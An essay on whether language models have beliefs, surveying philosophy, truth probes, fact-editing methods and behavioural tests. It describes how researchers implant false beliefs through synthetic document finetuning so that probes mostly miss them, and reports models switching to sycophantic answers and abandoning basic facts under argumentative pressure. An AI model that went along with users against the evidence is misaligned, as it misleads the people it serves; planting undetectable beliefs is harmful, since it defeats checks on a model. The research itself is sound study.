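Schwitzgebel leaves the conditions vague on purpose, since the stereotypes for human beliefs and personality traits are also vague. In March 2025 he asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and ended with cobalt, the correct answer. He judged that models of that time did not generally meet the conditions, though they probably did for common knowledge such as the capital of France. So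 a model can have some beliefs* and lack others, and a single verdict on the whole model would be misleading.

Robots are a clearer case because they act as well as answer questions. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. The robot returns to the drawer, tells a colleague that the pills are there, and starts searching when it finds the drawer empty. The easiest way to explain this is to say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects people will eventually drop the asterisk when they describe such robots.

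### Does belief require consciousness?

Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without any conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer, in the present sense of the word. When we ask what a friend thinks of our new coat, we want to know what she privately feels about it as well as what she will say. Most people would hesitate to attribute a belief to someone who says and does everything that fits it while inwardly thinking the opposite. Conversely, a paralysed person who can do nothing may clearly have beliefs because of what she thinks and feels.

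Behaviourists, interpretationists and representationalists do not need this condition. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a belief functions within a system of computations that may have little connection with experience. The unconscious inference from 3 to 8 shows that a conscious person can reason without noticing it, which seems to support them. It doesn't show whether something that is never conscious could have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's own examples don't settle this either, because a person who inwardly disagrees with what she says has a conflicting experience, while a machine may have none at all. He admits that people's intuitions probably differ about a being that behaves normally but has no experience.

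Most practical purposes don't require settling the dispute, because belief* covers whatever can be established without doing so. But anyone who says without qualification that a machine does or doesn't believe something is taking a side.

### A checklist for believers

Most of these accounts require a believer to perform the same five tasks, though they disagree about how well it must perform some of them. They also disagree about three further requirements, which concern what underlies this performance.

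| Requirement | What a believer does | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to evidence | Gains a belief when the evidence supports it, and tends to lose it when the evidence turns | Only in degree: Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum stress how often people defend beliefs they care about |
| Inference | Draws obvious conclusions from what it believes | Only in degree: no one draws them all |
| Joint work with desires | Acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true | Yes: Lewis and Egan build this in, but the conditions for belief* do not mention desires, and Mandelbaum suspects that psychology could do without them |
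| Stability | Keeps a belief over time unless something relevant changes | No, though nobody says exactly how long |
| Robustness across situations | Shows the belief in different tasks, settings and wordings | Yes: when behaviour conflicts, Schwitzgebel sees an in-between case, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum may see two opposing beliefs |
| The right inner process | Produces its own behaviour, and reuses information instead of looking up each response | Yes: a strict behaviourist would reject this |
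| Separate causes | Can act on one belief while another stays idle, even where no behaviour would reveal the difference | Yes: Dennett and Bogdan do not require it |
| Consciousness | Has experiences that fit the belief | Yes: Schwitzgebel requires it for full belief but not for belief* |

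## Looking for beliefs inside language models (2022–2026)

In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not rule out that a distributed network codes its propositions separately, and nobody had a good way to check. Researchers in the field of interpretability have since learned to record the activity of every unit in a language model as it processes a sentence, to alter some of that activity and watch the output, and to change chosen weights while leaving the rest alone. These methods let them test whether a trained network gains, loses or uses one piece of information without the others.

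Most early work examined a model's activity, where one would expect to find occurrent beliefs, rather than its weights, which would have to store any standing beliefs.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts something about a sentence from the internal activity the sentence produces in a model, without receiving the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to guessing from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is considering.

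At a given layer, researchers usually take the transformer's list of numbers for the last token, since attention has by then brought in information from the whole sentence. Call this list *h*, and let *μ* be the average of such lists over all the training sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a probe of the form

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

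Here σ is the logistic function, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. Training adjusts *w* until the result is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones.

Suppose *h* had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1), and training had produced *w* = (1.5, −0.5). A sentence with the activity (3, 0) differs from the average by (1, −1), so its total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the probe gives it a probability of 0.88. A sentence with the activity (1, 1) differs by (−1, 0), so its total is −1.5, and it gets 0.18. We can picture *w* as an arrow and the probe as measuring how far along it each sentence lies. In one of the models Poulis and colleagues studied, the arrow is in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

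The probe does the same arithmetic as a single unit in the network, so the model's later layers could use the information the probe finds. But a successful probe doesn't show that they do.

If the same truth direction works for sentences about Paris and sentences about penguins, it marks what those sentences have in common when the model treats them as true. It therefore corresponds to the attitude of believing, and even a perfect truth direction would not show how the model stores any particular proposition.

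### The early searches for a truth direction

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without telling it which sentences were true. As *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) explains, they relied on the logical relation between a statement and its negation. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a simpler method, training on sentences labelled true or false, and reported high accuracy in 2023.

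Levinstein and Herrmann soon noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. It remained poor even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

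Many properties coincide with truth in any set of sentences simple enough to label. For example, most of the true sentences are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting one of these properties instead of truth. Burns's method has the same problem, because if most Westerners believe a statement, they presumably disbelieve its negation.

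Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with data that included negations and pairs of statements joined by "and". They found directions that carried over from one topic to another, especially in larger models. Altering a model's activity along such a direction also changed its answers about whether statements were true, which is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone.

### What newer probes have found

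Poulis and colleagues tried probes at every layer, and their results help explain the trouble with negation. They trained the probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

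In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, probes that were nearly perfect on the plain sentences scored about 0 on the negated ones, meaning they got almost every comparison backwards. They had presumably detected something like whether the city and the country go together, regardless of the "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both sorts of sentence, so some of the earlier failures may have come from probing the model before it had finished processing the sentence.

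Other failures remained even at layer 25. One involved sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sentences of this type scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on a simpler two-city version scored only 0.57. The activity carried information about whether the longer sentences were true, but along a different direction from the one for the simpler sentences. Probes trained on one-step sums also did badly on sums with two or three steps. That result is harder to interpret, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the longer sums. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), we shouldn't expect its activity to show whether 13 is the correct answer.

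They also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. This could mean that there is no stable truth direction, or that the model processes a sentence differently when asked to judge it. People, too, can read a sentence without judging it, and reading and judging need not produce the same internal activity.

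Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested more kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ordinary moral judgments. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But such probes failed on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55 when a model had switched its answer to agree with a user who claimed, for instance, to have a PhD in mathematics. A single probe trained on all the material, including these lies, did well on all of it. Evidently, a general direction can exist even when a probe trained on one subject misses it, alongside narrower directions that work only for particular subjects.

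### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet before we call it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and meaning, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, and rewording a statement makes no difference. It must also extend to combinations, such as two statements joined by "and".
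- **Uniformity:** we can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job candidates.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people can have false beliefs, because they want the model's beliefs to help explain its success. They also need some settled questions to start from, much as someone learning an unknown language assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. They admit that they require uniformity partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for every subject, in which case it would in some sense have beliefs but no single representation of truth.

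The general direction found by Ying and colleagues does well on accuracy and badly on use. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, it separated true from false with an accuracy between 85 per cent, for logical claims, and 100 per cent, for lies about insider trading. To test use, they turned to a smaller Llama model and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type. They then pushed the model's activity along different truth directions and measured the change in

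log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Most of the narrow directions helped, raising this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5 per cent more probable relative to the wrong one, and a fall of 0.07 makes it about 7 per cent less so. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test contained only factual questions, so the result doesn't rule out that the model uses a general sense of truth. But it does show that a researcher can extract information that doesn't help the model produce its own answers. Fodor and McLaughlin had made a similar complaint about constituents that are merely recoverable.

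Use is the hardest of the four conditions to test. If we change a model's representation of a noun from singular to plural, the verb should change too. Changing its representation of a claim from "true" to "false" has no such fixed result. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but uses them to say different things.

None of these experiments makes a model gain or lose a standing belief. When researchers stop altering its activity, the model goes back to answering as before. They have to alter the weights to make a lasting change.

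### Finding and editing a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues described a way to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They ran the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded its activity. They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer produced "Paris". Finally, they repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the original activity at a different place. If this brought "Paris" back, that place had presumably carried the fact.

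The places with the greatest effect were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Much of the effect there came from the feedforward units that process each token after attention. Meng and colleagues treated the weights leading out of these units as a memory that takes in a pattern for the Eiffel Tower, called the key, and returns a pattern that leads to "Paris". To edit the fact, they changed the weights so that the same key produced a pattern leading to "Rome".

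The unit with two weights, introduced earlier to illustrate Forster and Saidel's point, can also illustrate this method. Its weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and the code for *p*, (1, 1), gave a total of 1.0. Suppose we want that total to be 2.0. In the simplest version of the edit, we add to the weights the shortfall times the key, divided by the key's squared length:

(2.0 − 1.0) × (1, 1) / 2 = (0.5, 0.5)

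The weights become 1.3 and 0.7, which brings the total for *p* to 2.0. The total for *q*, whose code is (1, −1), stays at 0.6 because the two changes cancel. But the total for a third proposition, whose code is (1, 0), unintentionally rises from 0.8 to 1.3. An edit leaves another fact unchanged only when their keys don't overlap. Meng and colleagues also adjusted the change to disturb common keys as little as possible.

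Their method worked very well by their own measures. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100.0 per cent of test cases, and for about 96 per cent of reworded prompts. For related subjects that should not have changed, such as other landmarks in Paris, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in about 75 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent before the edit.

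These figures count against the general claim that we can't change one item in a distributed network without disturbing the rest. The weights that Meng and colleagues edited are also used for many other facts, most of which seem to have survived. But the test measured only answers to short prompts, and two later findings make it doubtful that such edits change a belief.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing finds it. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing results for a particular fact were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best. An edit might add a signal that overrides the stored fact, much as a label stuck over an entry in an address book changes what readers find without altering the entry. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found where the belief is.

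The other finding, by Roi Cohen and colleagues in 2023, was that edited models often failed to change their answers to questions that depended on the new fact. Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. Propositional modularity allows a change in one belief to change others, and Egan's example of the unplugged phone shows that people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters. If an edit changes only the model's answer about where the tower is, the model has hardly gained a new belief.

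So a convincing edit has to leave unrelated beliefs alone *and* change those that depend on the new one. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, improves on the first requirement by allowing only changes that have no effect on a large sample of other keys. In the example with two weights, the change multiplied by each protected key would have to equal zero. We could protect *q* and still edit *p*, but if we also protected the third proposition, no change would be possible. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so it can protect many more keys and still be edited.

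### Implanting a belief with documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with two other ways of getting a model to accept a falsehood. One was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The other was synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train the model on thousands of AI-written news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the falsehood for granted.

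For each false claim, they mixed 40,000 such documents, each preceded by a special tag, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model brought up the new claim too often in reply to unrelated questions. This failure matters because we ordinarily expect a belief to have no effect when it is irrelevant.

One of their 24 claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Repeating this when asked for the right temperature is weak evidence that a model believes it, so Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, since hotter ovens wear out faster. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another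 model argue against the claim for four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the rest. With instructions, the model used the claim in new tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged. After training on documents, its answers usually fitted the claim in all these settings, even when challenged. Letting a model reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made little difference. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but the final answer was still 450°F.

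Training on documents was less effective when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case of believing, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has two conflicting representations and each task activates a different one.

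Slocum and colleagues also applied standard truth probes to the internal activations of models trained on synthetic documents. The probes generally classified the false claim as true and the claim it had replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. The researchers then tried to build a probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, some of which had been implanted in the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training had ended and three of the five about earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

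This is the best evidence so far that researchers can give a model a new belief and remove the one it contradicts. Whether the change happens on its own is a separate question. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to track neighbouring beliefs in two smaller Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. The table shows the average probabilities that the probes assigned before and after training. Related claims are those that the false claim makes more likely but does not imply.

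| False claim | Model | The claim itself | Related claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| | 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 3 billion | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| | 8 billion | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
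| | 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

Neither model behaved quite like someone who has learned one new fact and drawn the obvious conclusions. The smaller model carried each change over to related claims, but also changed its verdicts on unrelated ones, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The larger model mostly kept its unrelated verdicts stable, but failed to adjust the related ones in two cases out of three.

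The training also narrowed the gap between the average probabilities the probe gave to plainly true and plainly false statements. In the larger model, the gap was 0.88 before training and 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67 afterwards, depending on the claim. Training on conversations about booking flights did not reduce it, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the drop. It can also be hard to predict how far a change will spread. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, the effects of training on liberal or conservative conversations fade as questions become more distant in meaning, but still appear in a task that tests for gender bias.

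A defender of the 1990 argument could fairly point to these side effects. But Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether one item in such a network was doing something while another was not. Researchers can now measure how much implanting one claim shifts another. In the larger model, the results suggest that beliefs, if that is what these are, are partly separable.

### Propositional interpretability

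David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers should aim to explain models by their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. He called this propositional interpretability. Much existing work identifies the concepts a model represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. Chalmers wants to know what the model believes or desires about them. A model that believes a disaster has happened may act very differently from one that wants it to happen, though both represent the same disaster. An ambitious version of the project, which he calls thought logging, would keep a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system.

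#### Propositions or tagged concepts?

In a draft paper, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov doubts that anyone has found propositions in networks. One of Chalmers's examples is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. In Tsvetkov's view, this shows that the network has enough information to determine whether "the disc on E4 is black" is true, but the network might represent the square and the colour separately, with only the probe combining them.

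This can't be the whole explanation. One position might have a black disc on E4 and a white one on F4, and another might have the colours exchanged. If the network represented these squares and colours only as a loose collection of concepts, its activity would be the same for both positions, and no probe could tell them apart. Something in the activity must connect each colour with the right square.

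Tsvetkov discusses one form this connection might take. Jiahai Feng and colleagues gave models texts such as "Bob lives in Peru. Alice lives in Laos." They found that the activity for a name was roughly the sum of two parts, one for the name itself and one that served as a tag. Bob and Peru had matching tags, and so did Alice and Laos. A probe could use the tags to recover who lived where. Tsvetkov calls this associative binding and compares it to giving two files the same folder label, which doesn't merge their contents. A proposition would require structural binding, which combines the parts into a single representation, for example by joining the lists for Bob, living in and Peru into one longer list.

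The demand for a single list seems too strong. The words in a printed sentence are also separate marks, united by how readers use their arrangement. Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had found that swapping the tags makes a model swap its answers, so that it places Bob in Laos. The model therefore uses the tags as one would expect if they helped to represent where Bob lives. Fodor and McLaughlin might still deny that the result is a structured symbol, but neither Lewis's definition of belief nor Schwitzgebel's requires one.

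The objection is more persuasive about the relation between Bob and Peru. The tags connect the two, but nothing in this analysis represents *living in*. The same tags would presumably connect them if Bob had only visited Peru. The tags alone therefore don't determine which proposition the model has encoded, and we would also need to know how it represents the relation.

Tsvetkov raises two further problems. Even if a network encodes propositions, it may be hard to tell which of its states are beliefs and which are desires. A state may also fit so many propositions that listing them explains nothing. The second problem resembles Schwitzgebel's example of Cynthia, whose trip to the fridge fits a billion slightly different beliefs about beer. We choose a description of her that suits our purpose. We could choose the entries in a thought log the same way, though the log would then summarize the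 model's states instead of listing them all.

#### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes are too crude to distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A barrister who thinks her client is guilty may accept his innocence in court. There she reasons from it, defends it and keeps her other statements consistent with it, but she drops it at home. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what we accept depends on what is at stake. A representation of what a model accepts could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

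Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this worry. When they merely instructed a model to treat a false claim as true, standard probes usually classified the claim as true, but the model tended to give it up under pressure. We would expect much the same of acceptance, and the probes did not distinguish it from belief.

The same experiments suggest a reply to Friedman and Duede's objection. Slocum and colleagues could tell instructed models from trained ones because they also varied the setting and argued with the models. Researchers can run a probe in each of these settings and check whether its output changes with the evidence or the stakes. Friedman and Duede want interpretability to start from behaviour across many settings and to use internal methods as part of that study. Their objection counts against relying on a probe alone, which Chalmers's project need not do.

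They also worry that researchers find only the concepts they look for. Their example is the Othello network, where the simplest probes did much better with "mine" and "yours" than with "black" and "white". But this example can be read as evidence against the worry, because the difference is evidence about how the network itself divides up the board, and a researcher who had begun with the wrong concepts was able to find that out.

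### Agents that write down their memories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences, so anyone can read the agents' apparent beliefs. Their main example is a group of characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. When a character observes something, the program adds a sentence to its memory file. The language model rates each memory's importance, and the program selects those relevant to the present situation. The model then draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as events unfold.

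One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She went round the town inviting people to it and asking what they would like to do, and she added their suggestions to her plan. Her many conversations would be hard to make sense of without mentioning the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet Fodor's conditions for having beliefs and desires, because the stored sentences have meanings, affect what the agent does, and do so in roughly the way commonsense psychology predicts. They add that these agents have a language of thought, which is English.

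The agents also pass the tests that Network A failed. A programmer can remove one belief by deleting one line. If Clouseau were such an agent, we could check the program's record to see whether the program had retrieved the sentence about the hotel or the one about the train before he accused the butler. Ramsey and colleagues found the same kind of separate storage in the semantic networks of the 1970s, but in these agents a distributed network reads and writes the sentences.

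A stored sentence is not enough for a belief, though, because the language model might not use it, just as Andi doesn't use the sentence about giraffes in her head. One could also object that the sentences have meaning only because English speakers gave it to them, whereas a belief should mean something to the believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the sentence about the party guides the agent's planning even if no person ever reads it. But it does so only because the language model processes English appropriately, so this answer depends on what is inside the model.

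For the beliefs that a Smallville character keeps in its memory file, the believer has to be the whole system of the model, the file and the program that connects them. The characters all use the same language model, GPT-3.5, but have different memory files. One of them plans a party that another hasn't yet heard about. If the model were the believer, it would both know and not know about the party. Deleting a line from one character's file would also change what that character is disposed to do, without changing any of the model's weights.

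In 1998, Clark and Chalmers had defended a similar conclusion about people. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook as readily as others recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Many philosophers disagree, because Otto has to perceive his notebook to use it. This objection applies less clearly to a language agent, because its program can place a stored sentence directly in the model's input, and the model has no other memory of the previous day.

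But a Smallville character's file leaves out most of what she takes for granted, such as that guests need to know the time of a party, or that a party in February is not a party in June. That knowledge comes from the language model's weights, which all the characters share. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that questions about representation apply first to the language model, and questions about dispositions to act apply first to the chatbot built on it. An agent's beliefs about yesterday may be as separate as diary entries, while the general knowledge it needs to act on them remains distributed and superposed in the network.

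## Testing behaviour for beliefs and desires (2024–2026)

On a dispositional or interpretationist account, a language model has a belief if its answers and actions fit together well enough, even if nobody can find the belief inside it. For example, someone who thinks a patient is probably ill should say so when asked, recommend a test, accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds, and give much the same answer when a colleague rewords the question.

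People don't fully pass such tests. They state a probability and then refuse a bet that is favourable at that probability, or change a decision when someone describes the same options differently. A test that required perfect consistency would exclude every known believer, so researchers have to ask how much of a model's behaviour a belief would predict.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether nine models act as if they had beliefs. They treated a model's degree of belief about a case as a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which each of its answers reflects imperfectly. If the model acts as if it had a belief, an observer who estimates *z* from some of its answers should be able to predict the others.

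They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases came from a US health survey, and the unknown fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. The social cases came from recorded games of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles talk and vote to expel the werewolves among them. The unknown fact was whether a particular player was a werewolf. The scientific cases described survey experiments, and the model had to judge whether the average response was higher in one condition than in the other.

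Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, and the model answered with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of these asked only for the decision, and the other 12 also gave instructions about when to act. Four specified a probability above which the model should screen, four specified how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one, and four offered a bet that the patient was ill.

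Smolin and Wilder matched these instructions so that they called for the same decisions. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected gain is *rp* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, one should accept the bet if the probability is above a third. The threshold for screening is also a third if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder used *r* values of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

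#### Why the links need restrictions

The test would show little if *z* could be linked to the answers in any way. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns. If we divided the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals and assigned one pattern to each, some value of *z* would fit whatever the model did. Random answers would still be impossible to predict, but a model that followed a regular, senseless rule could pass, such as one that screened only patients whose risk it put at 10 or 60 per cent.

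Smolin and Wilder therefore restricted the links. They required the probability of a "yes" to rise with *z* along a simple curve with two adjustable numbers. They also required the model's stated probability to be centred on *z*, which put *z* on the scale of a probability. Finally, they assumed that the answers are independent of one another once *z* is known, so *z* had to account for any correlation between them.

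For instructed decisions, they also used a stricter rule that was the same for all three framings:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit *z* − logit τ]

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). τ is the threshold in the instructions, α is the model's general leaning toward or against acting, and β measures how sharply its decisions change as *z* passes τ.

Let α = 0, β = 3 and τ = 1/3, so the odds at the threshold are 1/2. If *z* = 0.5, its odds are 1, twice the threshold odds, so the odds of acting are 2³, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If *z* = 0.25, its odds are 1/3, two thirds of the threshold odds, so the odds of acting are (2/3)³, or 8 to 27, a probability of about 0.23. With β = 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.59 and 0.45, and the belief would make much less difference to what the model did.

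#### What the test found

Smolin and Wilder fitted the links on one set of cases and made predictions for another. They inferred *z* from the three judgments of likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the judgments.

They measured success partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model answered the same question differently in each. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers (R²). Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

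The rule for instructed decisions also carried over to new material. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both framing and domain at once. Its predictions for the best models still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but its predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate.

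Weaker models also showed framing effects. For example, they often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction worded differently. This need not be irrational, since a cautious person might do the same. But the strongest models largely lacked this effect, and their decisions changed close to the thresholds in the instructions. For these models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together.

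These results are good evidence that a capable model's judgments and decisions about a case draw on the same estimate, as they must to meet the robustness requirement on believers. They count against the older complaint that models' statements have little to do with their choices. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled whether the estimate is a belief.

Caution is warranted partly because a short program could pass the medical part of the test by calculating each patient's risk and comparing it with the threshold. But a simple mechanism would explain everything that program did, as it would for a thermostat, whereas nobody has a simple formula that covers a language model's answers about kidneys, werewolves and surveys.

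The test is also narrow. Every question concerned a fact with two possible values, and every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. Most beliefs have consequences that nobody has asked about, and guide a series of actions rather than one. More importantly, 12 of the 13 decisions came with instructions about what to aim for. The test shows that models can combine an estimate with a goal someone gives them, but not whether they have goals of their own.

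### Holding to a belief under pressure

A believer should also keep a belief until it has some reason to change it. In early 2025, Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes would not choose. He concluded that it probably had no belief* on the matter. This is weaker evidence than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confusion about the periodic table, since many people have no settled view about waffles. Developers have since replaced both models, and Schwitzgebel expected the situation to change quickly, so these examples don't show how the best models of late 2026 handle common facts.

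Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried harder to dislodge beliefs. They chose five propositions that most people would never seriously reconsider: that the earth is round, that two and two make four, that evolution is true, that people have landed on the moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argued against each one over a 20-turn conversation, without offering any evidence about the proposition. In some turns they appealed to friendship or trust. In others they argued that a language model has no real knowledge, or used something the model had already conceded.

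Every model that Sokol and colleagues tested in October 2025 eventually endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment, usually within three to eight turns. By February 2026, some newer models rejected the appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with the argument, but the researchers still got each of them to give in. Typically, a model first admitted that its confidence only reflected its training data, then accepted that it could not be sure of the particular fact, and finally withdrew its claim.

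The February results therefore supersede the finding that friendly pressure alone can make any leading model abandon a basic fact, but not the finding that a sceptical argument can do so, although developers have released newer models since then.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five propositions were not core beliefs for these models, at least under the conditions they tested. People who can't answer a clever argument that they know nothing can admit defeat and still believe that the earth is round. When the models gave in, none of them did this. But Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations, so the contrast with human believers remains a prediction.

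Their way of counting may also make failure look more common than it is. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave in during any of them. A model that gives in during one conversation in ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of doing so at least once in five. Over 25 conversations, five for each proposition, the chance is about 93 per cent. The results show that a model can be talked out of these claims, but not how often it happens.

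It is also unclear whether a model that gives in has changed its mind or is just going along with the user, much as a barrister accepts a client's innocence in court. Sokol and colleagues excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but they recognise that a model could play along without saying so. We could learn more by asking the model to plan a flight from Auckland to Santiago after it agrees that the earth is flat. If its route still assumed a round earth, its agreement would have been mostly verbal.

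Resisting every challenge would not be a sign of belief either, because a believer should respond to evidence. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, designed a test that separates the two. Each of their 36 scenarios has four versions, with or without relevant evidence and with or without pressure from someone who wants a particular answer. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that a patient needs antibiotics:

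| | No pressure | Pressure to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant evidence | 40% | 50% |
| Evidence of infection | 70% | 76% |

This example applies Guo and Cui's calculation to invented numbers. Evidence raises the probability by 30 points without pressure and by 26 with it, an average of 28. Pressure raises it by 10 points without evidence and by 6 with it, an average of 8. For an ideal believer, the average effect of evidence would be large and the average effect of pressure would be zero.

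They applied the test only to small models (8 to 12 billion weights), so their results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. Comparisons between models could change with the answer format or the choice of neutral message. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move in the opposite direction from the one requested. That is also a failure, since someone who disagrees with her manager merely because he is insistent is still letting his insistence affect her judgment.

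### Dispositions to act

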